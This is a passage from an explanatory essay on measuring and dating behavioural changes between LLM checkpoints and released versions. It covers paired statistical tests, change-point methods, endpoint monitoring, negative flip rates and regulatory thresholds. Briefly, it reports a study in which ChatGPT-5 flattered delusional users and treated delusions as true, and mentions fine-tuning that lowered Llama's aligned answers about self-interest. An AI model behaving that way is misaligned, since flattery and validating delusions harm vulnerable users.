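Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that only items whose results differ between the two tests affect a paired comparison. Pairing helps more when fewer items change.

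| Comparison | Items needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|
| Different items, rates near 35% | 1,430 |
| Same items, 34% switch | 1,070 |
| Same items, 20% switch | 620 |
| Same items, 10% switch | 310 |

From SFT to DPO, 18 of the 76 tasks switched on and 8 switched off, so 34% changed. Pairing the results by task lowers the standard error of that comparison only from 7.5 to 6.5 points. An unpaired comparison would need about 1.3 times as many tasks to match it. The gain is usually larger. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) reanalysed 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15.

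The rise at DPO is not significant at the 5% level, since the exact probability from the earlier comparison is about 8%. McNemar's test, published in 1947, checks whether the switches are lopsided by dividing the squared difference between the two counts by their sum. Here that gives (18 − 8)²/26 = 3.85, just above the 5% threshold of 3.84, but the threshold is an approximation, and the exact probability is more reliable with only 26 switches. With this much switching, a test would need about 150 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size.

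Kotawala reports an equally narrow case, where two models' scores on HellaSwag differ significantly under the approximation (p = 0.049) but not under the exact test (p = 0.054). He also warns against reading an unresolved gap as equality, so the DPO result doesn't show that the rate stayed the same.

Some items switch even when the model hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B more than 25,000 test questions, then repeated the test on the same setup, with different software, and on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong, because rounding errors add up differently from run to run. These switches went both ways about equally often, so they don't bias McNemar's test, but they would inflate a raw count of switches. Kaplan's null test measured the same kind of noise.

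Repeated answers reduce the noise further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise caused by the choice of questions and noise caused by a model answering the same question differently each time. In a comparison of two training runs on a coding benchmark, the second kind was about six times as large as the first. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. However, averaging also spreads a sudden change across all five checkpoints, which makes it harder to tell when the change happened. Asking each question five times at one checkpoint avoids this problem but requires five times as many answers.

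An easier safeguard is to check how much the score normally varies. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that the benchmarks whose scores varied most among a run's final checkpoints also varied most when researchers changed the random seed or the order of the training data. A jump no larger than this normal variation is poor evidence of a boundary.

### Change points

Change-point detection uses the whole series instead of one pair of neighbours. A simple version tries every possible split and compares the average scores before and after it. The split with the largest difference is the estimated change point. Suppose eight checkpoints score 30, 32, 31, 29, 45, 47, 44 and 46. Splitting them in the middle gives averages of 30.5 and 45.5, a difference of 15. Moving the split one checkpoint earlier or later reduces the difference to about 11 or 12.

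Like clustering, the method always returns an answer, even when there is no sudden change to find. If a score rises by the same amount at every checkpoint, every split gives the same difference between the two averages. For the scores 1 to 8, that difference is always 4. Noise then determines which split has the largest difference, and it has the most influence near the ends, where one of the averages includes only a few checkpoints.

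This may explain why Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) got very different dates from two methods in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*. They trained a small model for 30,800 steps and tracked its preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in 67 categories. They dated the changes with the method above, which they call CUSUM, and with a software library, ruptures. In the nine categories where the correct preference emerged late, CUSUM put the change at step 20,367 on average and ruptures at step 6,994.

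Many of their individual CUSUM dates lie close to the beginning or end of training, such as steps 350 and 28,000, as expected from gradual changes. The ruptures dates look more consistent, but in the detailed table they take only five values between 3,450 and 9,750, probably because the library considers only every fifth data point by default. At least for the late group, the dates depend more on the method than on the model.

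Change-point methods also miss real changes. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three of them on training runs of an encoder, a network that turns its input into an internal representation. The researchers knew when each representation had begun to get worse. Even the best combinations of signal and method, chosen in hindsight, raised some false alarms and detected only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs (passes through the data). The methods did poorly partly because several signals kept improving while the representation got worse.

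### Bisection

When testing every checkpoint is impractical, a tester can search by bisection, checking the first and last checkpoints, then the middle one, and keeping whichever half contains the change. Each further test halves the remaining stretch, so 11 tests after the first two are enough to find a single change among 1,400 checkpoints.

This search works only if the behaviour crosses the threshold once. OLMo 3's instrumental rate, for example, was 25% at SFT and 12% in the final model. A search for when it passed 30% could not begin, because both ends are below the threshold. Yet the measured rate crosses 30% twice, upward between SFT and DPO and downward between RLVR steps 600 and 800. A search that started with one end above the threshold and the other below it would have found one crossing, but it could have missed others.

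Noise is also a problem for bisection, because one wrong decision sends the search into the wrong half for good. If each of 11 decisions is right 90% of the time, all of them are right only 31% of the time. Real searches do somewhat better because decisions far from the crossing are easy. The last few decisions are harder and need the most test items because they are close to the crossing. It is therefore safer to start with a coarse survey of evenly spaced checkpoints, then bisect any gap where a change appears.

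### Choosing a tolerance

A large enough test will find a significant difference between almost any two checkpoints, so someone has to decide how large a change matters. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, propose a definition. A behavioural shift occurs when a measured behaviour *B* changes by more than a tolerance ε from one version to the next:

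|*B*(*M*ₜ) − *B*(*M*ₜ₋₁)| > ε.

The tolerance depends on the measure and on how people use the model. In one example, three versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent help in 85%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With a tolerance of 10 points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift.

Under the same tolerance, OLMo 3's rises at DPO and at step 200 both count as shifts, although neither is clearly distinguishable from noise. The fall from 46% at step 200 to 12% in the final model is by far the largest change in the series, but it contains no shift because no two consecutive checkpoints differ by more than 9.2 points. If the developers had saved only steps 200, 600 and 1,375 of that stretch, the same decline would contain two shifts of more than 14 points each.

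The definition therefore has the same problem as the dialect continuum, where small differences add up. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

The tolerance must also suit the size of the test. If 26 of 76 tasks switched at random between every pair of neighbours, two or three of the 15 comparisons would differ by more than 10 points without any real change, and the series has two that do. Evaluators would do better to choose the tolerance from the consequences of a change, before seeing the results, and then work out how many items they need to detect a change of that size. For a medical assistant, even a 9-point drop in urgent referrals could be far too much.

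### Models behind an interface

Most users reach commercial models through an endpoint, an address where they send text and receive an answer. They can't choose checkpoints, but they can query the endpoint every hour and look for the moment something changes. Testing only whether the model changed can be far cheaper than testing how its behaviour changed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends an endpoint the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. In controlled tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a method based on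 100 algebra questions.

The study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes, so the number of real changes is unknown. The strict threshold should have kept false alarms rare, but it would also have missed subtle changes. The method can't tell new weights from new hardware. In one flagged case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

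In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through one large gateway returned log probabilities. They therefore developed a detector that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely output. On a dialect map, these prompts would lie on the isogloss.

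The method gets its sensitivity from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. If the raw scores of two tokens differ by *g*, the probability of choosing the higher one over the other at temperature *T* is

1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)).

Suppose an update moves *g* from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect the change. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few answers are enough. The hidden cut-off that can make a gradual improvement look sudden helps here, because the aim is to detect the smallest possible change.

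The team found at least one border input for more than three quarters of 131 endpoints. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these, a switch that sent requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

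Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, come closer to measuring behaviour. Their Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares this fingerprint with an earlier one. It reports a change once the evidence from successive fingerprints passes a threshold. In controlled tests, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, new serving software and compressed weights at the next fingerprint, but it needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

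They took fingerprints hourly in that test, so the alarm came about 18 hours after the change, and anyone who used the alarm to date the change would have placed it that much too late. A real change may also have nothing to do with the weights. After one alarm in December 2025, the provider Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier because a machine had failed.

A user who needs to know whether refusals or accuracy changed still has to run a behavioural test of the right size. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using the cheap monitor to decide when to run one, which would save money without losing much precision about the date. But the model may have changed even if the monitor detects nothing. For example, a provider could make answers shorter without affecting the first token, and a method that reads only that token would miss the change.

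## What separates one released version from the next?

A monitor can detect that the model behind an endpoint has changed, but most people learn of a new model from its name. One way to check whether a new name coincides with a bundle of changes in behaviour is to count the answers that differ between the models before and after the name change.

### Answers gained and lost

A negative flip is a question that the old version answers correctly and the new version answers wrongly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of questions the old version answered correctly. They gave both versions the same questions and switched off the randomness in the answers.

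One of their pairs was Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, open models released seven months apart. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, the older model got 1,245 right. The newer one got 365 of those wrong, but its overall accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher. The other figures in this table follow from these, to within one question because of rounding.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
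|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| **Old version wrong** | 428 | 1,327 | 1,755 |
| **Total** | 1,308 | 1,692 | 3,000 |

The new version scored 43.6% and the old one 41.5%, but the new version missed 365 questions that the old one had answered correctly. These losses make up 29.3% of the old version's correct answers, a figure called the negative flip rate. The new version also gained 428 correct answers, and accuracy shows only the difference between the gains and the losses. On a map with one isogloss per question, 793 lines would separate the two versions. That is 26% of the questions, whereas at most 2.8% of answers switched when researchers reran an unchanged Llama model. The versions still have a lot in common, since the new one would have lost about 56% of the old one's correct answers if their successes had been unrelated.

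Some researchers divide the losses by all the items instead, which would make the rate for this update 12.2%. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counts this way, so the change in accuracy is the share of items corrected minus the share lost. In one of Zhang's tests, teaching a model to decline unanswerable questions lowered its accuracy on 5,626 answerable ones by only 0.37 percentage points. The model lost 62 correct answers and corrected 41 wrong ones.

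A model can produce negative flips without losing an ability. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, Qwen2.5 got 147 of 448 right, or 33%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest blindly, about two thirds of its correct answers were lucky. Guessing blindly again would miss three quarters of those, giving a flip rate of about 51% even if the new version still knew everything the old one did. The observed rate was 41.5%, so these flips are weak evidence that the update damaged the model's knowledge.

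### Version numbers and measured change

Sheng and Lu compared five updates between fairly similar models on six benchmarks. They treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the newer model was so much stronger. The table shows each update's average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, and its negative flip rates, in percent. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval and MBPP contain programming tasks.

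| Update | Average gain | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 4 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 7 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 9 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 20 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

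Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations, but in all 30 the new version missed some questions that the old one had answered correctly. Version numbers are poor predictors of both the gains and the losses. Average accuracy rose more from Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 than from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, although Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, which probably lowered its accuracy.

The flip rate also depends on the test. On MMLU-Pro, all five updates lost between 25% and 30% of the old correct answers, even though accuracy fell slightly for Llama and rose by 14 points for Gemma. On MATH, the rate ranged from 5% to 55%. The new Mistral lost 248 of the old version's 449 correct answers on that test, although its accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The HumanEval figures are much less certain because each is based on only 10 to 17 flips.

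Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that would identify the lost answers (negative flips) without an answer key. One signal was the new model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Others measured how much the two versions' probabilities for the same text differed. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a lost answer as riskier than a kept one, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

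Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. It was less reliable on competition maths and code, where adding a measure of disagreement helped more often, though not for every update. For Gemma on HumanEval, confidence scored 0.42, worse than chance. No signal was best across all tasks and updates, and combining several measures of disagreement rarely beat using the best one alone.

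Those scores cover only questions that the old version got right, and a user wouldn't know in advance which ones those are. Over all the MMLU-Pro questions, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong. In three trials, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. Accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, because switching back restores some correct answers but loses others that the new version had corrected. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment might do worse.

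### Claude versions on programming tasks

A company that builds software on a model may care less about average accuracy than about whether its own requests still work. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) wrote 25 prompts of the kind such a company might use, covering authentication code, data validation, and structured output such as JSON. They ran each prompt three to five times through Claude's web interface, on seven models from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6.

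Code for authentication and database queries stayed stable, but output on the JSON tasks changed from version to version. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4.5 returned errors too early. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON. Any of these differences could break a program written for the old format, even if the newer model were better in every other respect.

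The comparison was small and manual, and the paper gives examples instead of failure rates. It also mixes versions with product tiers. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are separate lines of models, so a difference between Haiku 3.5 and Opus 4.6 might have little to do with age.

One database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests, then failed a safe-encoding check the next day, which Chishti and colleagues take as a sign of a silent change. However, they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the failure just as well. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) shows the value of repeating such a test. It found two apparent gaps between model versions, each based on a single run of the older model, but a second round about a day later confirmed only one.

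### One name, several models

Behaviour can also change while the name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues studied how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another language model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. To compare replies over time, the researchers had GPT-5 grade them for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

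An October 2025 test of ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API, under the name gpt-5-chat-latest, used the same 14 prompts that the SpiralBench benchmark had run under that name in August. The model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but by October good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar factor.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to produce a reversal of that size. A difference in method is also unlikely to explain it, because the results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed over the same two months. Kaplan points out that OpenAI can direct this name to updated versions, as the word "latest" suggests. A researcher who reports only the name has therefore not identified the model.

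A model's behaviour also depends on where people use it. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI offers that API model specifically for evaluating the app's behaviour. They also found that ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour as ChatGPT-5 in the app.

Grok 4 changed on the web but not through the API. According to *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), the web version rated a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science anywhere from 10 to 92 in October 2025, and consistently between 70 and 75 two weeks later. The average rating through the API stayed at 24.8. A change to the web version's system prompt (its standing instructions) would explain this without any change to the weights. Faults in the serving system can have similar effects. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's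 account of bugs in August 2025, when routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) provides the most detailed record of such changes. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, five chatbot configurations from three companies scored 40 past actions of US presidents and 15 imaginary reforms, giving a confidence level and a short comment with each score. Three of the services changed while their model or product names stayed the same, and the changes affected different measures.

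| Service and period | Length of comments | Confidence about past actions | Scores for past actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, from 27 September | Three times as long | Fell by about 1 point out of 5 | Milder |
| Sonnet 5, on six days | 16% longer | No significant change | Little change |
| Opus 5, on five days | No change | Fell by about half a point | Closer to zero |

Mistral's change is a good example of a bundle. All eight quantities that Vasilyev compared shifted, and for five of them the daily values before and after the switch did not overlap. Users saw little more than a renamed option in the menu. Sonnet 5 changed its style and its view of the reforms while its scores for past actions stayed much the same, and on those six days it also reported a later knowledge cutoff. Opus 5 became more neutral without changing its style or its reported cutoff, then returned to normal on the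 day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Comment length alone would not have revealed the change in Opus, nor would the scores for past actions alone have revealed the change in Sonnet.

In Vasilyev's data, switching to another company's model usually changed the answers more than waiting 25 days did. The score for a past action runs from −5 to +5, and two runs of the same Claude or Gemini configuration on one day differed by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. After 25 days, the difference was about 0.5 to 0.6, partly because Vasilyev shuffled the questions every day. Different models tested on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88, apart from two settings of Opus 5, which were nearly alike. Mistral was the exception, since its answers 25 days apart differed by about 1.0, the largest difference in the study, even though the product name stayed the same.

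### Distances between model families

Vasilyev's comparison rests on one kind of judgment, but Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured the distance between models over a broad range of text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, they collected 11,000 texts from each model and trained a classifier to identify which model had written a text outside its training data. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek models from 2024, where guessing would give 20%. With four sizes of Qwen2.5, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

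The two tests have different numbers of options, so comparing them fairly means adjusting for chance. The first result is 96% of the way from chance to a perfect score, because (97.1 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.96, and the second is 46% of the way. The families are much easier to tell apart than the sizes, just as a listener might easily distinguish Danish from German but struggle with the dialects of two neighbouring Danish villages.

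The classifier also compared the Qwen2.5 sizes in pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Sizes are in billions of weights.

| | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7B** | 77.0% | 81.2% | 83.4% |
| **14B** | | 63.1% | 85.5% |
| **32B** | | | 84.8% |

On a perfect dialect continuum, the two ends of the chain would be the easiest to tell apart. Differences from the smallest model do grow with model size. But the 14B and 32B models are close to each other, while the 72B model is about equally far from all the others. The pattern looks more like a few villages with a gap before the last one than an evenly spaced chain.

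Models in the same family aren't always similar. The classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time, so post-training changed style more than any of the differences in size did. Sun and colleagues didn't compare successive releases, so the 59.8% doesn't measure the distance between one version and the next.

The classifier also responds to style more than to ability. Shuffling the words of each text barely reduced its accuracy, and it identified the chat models about half the time from the first token alone. Two versions could use the same stock phrases and still answer hundreds of exam questions differently.

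### Lines drawn by law

Governments also have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, and the boundaries they draw are much like the border that reclassified Danish dialects as Swedish. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Regulators therefore have to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.

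Under European Commission guidelines quoted by the news site PYMNTS, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification makes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". In practice, the Commission measures this by computing power. Its *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is based on a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk (those the AI Act treats as among the most advanced) and a third of 10²³ for the rest, according to the law firm Freshfields.

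Another law firm's guide, CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb for the underlying test, which is whether a change is significant. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

Computing power is easy to estimate, which is an advantage for a legal test, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that it is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. They also note that it is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples, so those two numbers give a sense of how high the legal threshold is.

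The smaller Olmo 3 trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so a company that retrained all its weights would need about 2 trillion more, a third of the original computing power, to become a provider. Kaplan's fine-tuning set had 6,000 medical answers, or 3 million tokens if we assume 500 per answer, which is less than 1/600,000 of that amount. Yet training on the harmful answers reduced Llama's share of aligned answers about self-interest by about 30 points. The threshold could also err in the other direction, since a company could use enough computing power to reach it and change very little.

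The one-third test makes more sense as a way to assign paperwork. The Commission wants most companies to be able to adapt models without documenting them from scratch, and even a company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its modification. But like any rule that looks at one step in a chain, the test can miss changes that add up. Suppose three companies modify a model in turn, each using a quarter of the original computing power. If regulators count each contribution separately, no company exceeds the threshold, although together they have used three quarters of the original amount.

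The one-third line doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour, however large, would therefore not have produced a new model in this sense. Providers must still keep their documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them and reduce the risks.

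California's compute threshold does apply to the original developer. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ in post-training would be covered, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

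Developers of such models must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new one or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", a phrase that Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes from the law. The law sets no computing threshold for "substantially", so a small but dangerous change could count. But it doesn't cover models below 10²⁶ operations, however much a fine-tune changes them. That cut-off may change, because the state must begin reviewing its definition of a frontier model by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

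### Rules set by developers and customers

California leaves part of the decision to the companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, must include the criteria that would trigger an update to the framework or a disclosure. Two developers could each follow their own rules and still draw the line at different points in training. One might require new safety tests after every round of reinforcement learning, while another might wait for a new pretrained model.

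Small changes can add up unnoticed under such rules too, unless the developer compares each version with the last one that went through full safety testing. Rules tied to releases also don't cover changes made between them, such as a new system prompt. Whether that matters depends on the risk, since such a prompt is unlikely to add to a model's knowledge of chemistry but could easily affect how it treats a delusional user.

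Customers can set their own boundaries between versions. Chishti and colleagues suggest that a company write down what it needs from a model and block any version that falls short. In their example, the code must pass more than 95% of the database tests, every JSON output must be valid, and the security checks must find no violations.

This kind of line follows the behaviour the customer depends on, regardless of the version name or the amount of training. It can miss behaviour the customer didn't test, as well as rare failures in the behaviour they did test. A model that passes 25 out of 25 independent security tests could still fail about 11% of the time, at the 95% confidence level.

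## Where does the comparison with dialects fail?

A company can draw a line between two model versions wherever its own requests stop working, without a theory of how models change. An isogloss comes with a theory of how language changes, based on people in a territory talking to one another. A training run has no such territory or people, which limits what a bundle of crossing points can prove. Other ideas from linguistics fit parts of a model's history better.

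### A sequence instead of a territory

An isogloss on a map is a line, so two that run side by side for 200 kilometres coincide at every village along the way, which is hard to attribute to chance. In a training run, each isogloss is a single point, so two changes can coincide only once. Suppose researchers save 21 checkpoints and each of 100 items changes in one of the 20 gaps at random. On average five items change per gap, but there is roughly a 40% chance that some gap contains ten or more, which a tester could easily mistake for a small bundle. Better evidence would come from training the model again with another seed and checking whether the same items change together.

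A single training run also has no coasts, cities or bays, so nothing in it corresponds to the forces that straighten and gather isoglosses in Burridge's model. The Rhenish fan has a counterpart only where training branches. If developers start several fine-tunes from one checkpoint, the same items may change together on one branch and at scattered points on another. An isogloss is then a point on a branch, separating the versions trained from that point onward from all the others, and one item may need several such points.

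### One model, many answers

If half the answers from a village are *Appel*, half the villagers may always say it, or everyone may say it half the time. A checkpoint is a single system, so a probability of one half means that it answers the same prompt both ways. Separate answers to that prompt are also independent, so the usual formulas for sampling error are more accurate than they are for villagers who talk to each other every day.

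Ogura and Wang, in *Lexical Diffusion and Neogrammarian Regularity*, distinguish the spread of a change from word to word within one person's speech from its spread from person to person. Only the spread from word to word has a parallel in a checkpoint, so the comparison loses a whole dimension of language change. Explanations based on age, class or prestige don't apply either. Researchers can create a kind of population by training with many seeds, as Zhao and colleagues did, but those runs don't influence each other.

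*Looking forward* (Mansfield and Wilcox, 2024) describes research on language evolution that models variation between individuals, whereas linguists traditionally treated a language as one uniform code. Speakers in a village vary too much for that uniform treatment to be accurate, but it is nearly accurate for a single model checkpoint.

### Influence in one direction

Neighbouring dialects change each other. *Exploring Diachronic and Diatopic Changes in Dialect Continua* (Çelikkol, Körber and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of *bissel* ("a bit") in regional newspapers from 2005 to 2023. Its use held steady in Austria but rose in Bavaria and, more recently, in central eastern Germany. Burridge's model depends on this kind of influence.

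An earlier checkpoint is a saved file, so a later one cannot influence it, although developers may train a new model on text that an old one wrote. The best explanation of why isogloss bundles last therefore does not apply to models. Swiss German speakers may keep a border in place by avoiding features from the other side, but a bundle in training needs another cause, such as a shared skill, answer format or reward.

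Researchers know much more about the possible causes of a change between model versions than about those of a change in a dialect. *Reflexes of Grammar in Patterns of Language Change* (Kroch 1989) begins with the complaint that historical linguists can't run experiments. Model developers can restart from a saved checkpoint, leave out one training stage, and see whether the change still happens. They also know the step at which training switched from supervised fine-tuning to direct preference optimization.

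Linguists have to infer the cause of a change from the shape of its curve. *Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (2014) treats an abrupt start as a sign of outside influence and a smooth one as a sign that speakers adopted the form from each other. With training records, we could test whether an abrupt start indicates outside influence, because the date of that influence is known. The date alone would not identify the cause, since a new training stage usually brings new data, a new objective and a new learning rate at once. OLMo 3's instrumental responses also kept falling long after RLVR had begun.

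### Dividing a history into periods

Checkpoints form an ordered series with influence in one direction, which looks more like the history of a single language than like a dialect map. Historical linguists also have to divide time into periods, and they often use equal intervals. Hilpert and Gries (2016), in *Quantitative approaches to diachronic corpus linguistics*, show how this can go wrong. Hilpert had studied which verbs follow *shall* in six 70-year periods and had combined the periods into three pairs. A later analysis found that the third and fourth periods, which he had paired, were the least alike of all neighbours. Grouping checkpoints by release name could likewise put dissimilar neighbours together.

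Their alternative, variability-based neighbour clustering, works like dialect clustering, except that it merges only adjacent periods. The example below applies it to an invented series of five checkpoints that refuse 10%, 14%, 50%, 56% and 30% of a set of requests.

| Step | Current averages | Differences between neighbours | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 14, 50, 56, 30 | 4, 36, 6, 26 | Checkpoints 1 and 2 |
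| 2 | 12, 50, 56, 30 | 38, 6, 26 | Checkpoints 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 12, 53, 30 | 41, 23 | 3–4 with 5 |
| 4 | 12, 45.3 | 33.3 | All five |

The penalty for merging jumps from 6 to 23 at step 3, which is a reason to stop before that step and keep three stages: checkpoints 1–2, 3–4 and 5. At the same step, ordinary clustering would join checkpoint 5 to checkpoints 1 and 2, skipping checkpoints 3 and 4, because checkpoint 5 is only 18 points from the early pair.

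In Hilpert's *Variability-based neighbor clustering with historical corpus data*, the English *get*-passive (as in "he got hired") rises from 29.5 uses per million words in the 1920s to 177.3 in the 2000s. Merging neighbouring decades leaves four stages of very unequal length: the 1920s–30s, the 1940s–80s, the 1990s and the 2000s.

Gries and Stoll (2009), in *Finding Developmental Groups in Acquisition Data*, applied the method to 123 recordings of a child learning Russian. They divided each difference in average sentence length by the spread of the individual lengths, so that noisy recordings would not create stages. For checkpoints, dividing by the standard error of the difference could serve the same purpose.

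This method, too, would divide an even continuum. If the five checkpoints rose evenly from 10% to 50%, the successive mergers would join groups 10, 10, 15 and 25 points apart. The last split would fall after checkpoint 2 or checkpoint 3, depending on how the program broke ties. A wide gap at the final merger is therefore evidence of a boundary only if it is clearly wider than an even continuum would produce.

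The method is good at exposing odd data points. When Gries and Hilpert traced the change from *giveth* to *gives* in old letters, 1509 and 1544 each formed a separate group, and they removed both years as outliers. The method would also isolate the checkpoints at which Pythia's outputs changed and then changed back. Removing those would be harder to justify, because an odd year may reflect one unusual letter-writer, but an odd checkpoint is a real model that someone could release.

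Clustering data on a single behaviour shows only the stages of that behaviour. *Modeling the dynamics of language change* (2021) compared several changes in the history of Polish and found no clear moment when the language as a whole changed. When the new ending *-bym* had almost completely replaced *-bych*, the new form *większy* ("bigger") had barely reached a 50% share. Separate changes accumulated in Polish, much as most of the evidence on training runs suggests they do in models.

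Çelikkol and colleagues describe another way to find periods, which doesn't require choosing features first. Researchers measured the distance between periods of Portuguese by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well, and found three main periods between the twelfth and twentieth centuries. Testers could adapt this by measuring how well each checkpoint predicts text written by the others.

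### S-curves and the constant rate

Many linguistic changes follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. *Frequency patterns of semantic change* (2017) cites a survey of about forty cases, but also an analysis of thirty changes in which some followed an exponential curve. A plausible reason for the S-curve is that a form spreads through a community when people who use it meet people who don't. If *p* is the share of users, the number of such meetings is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), and growth at that rate produces the logistic curve, which is S-shaped.

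A model can produce the same S-curve without any contact between speakers. If each training step raises one answer's raw score relative to another's by a constant amount, the softmax makes that answer's probability follow a logistic curve. An S-curve in a training run is therefore not evidence that anything spread as it does through a population.

Kroch's own claim is about how curves compare across contexts. He wrote the logistic as

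ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *k* + *st*,

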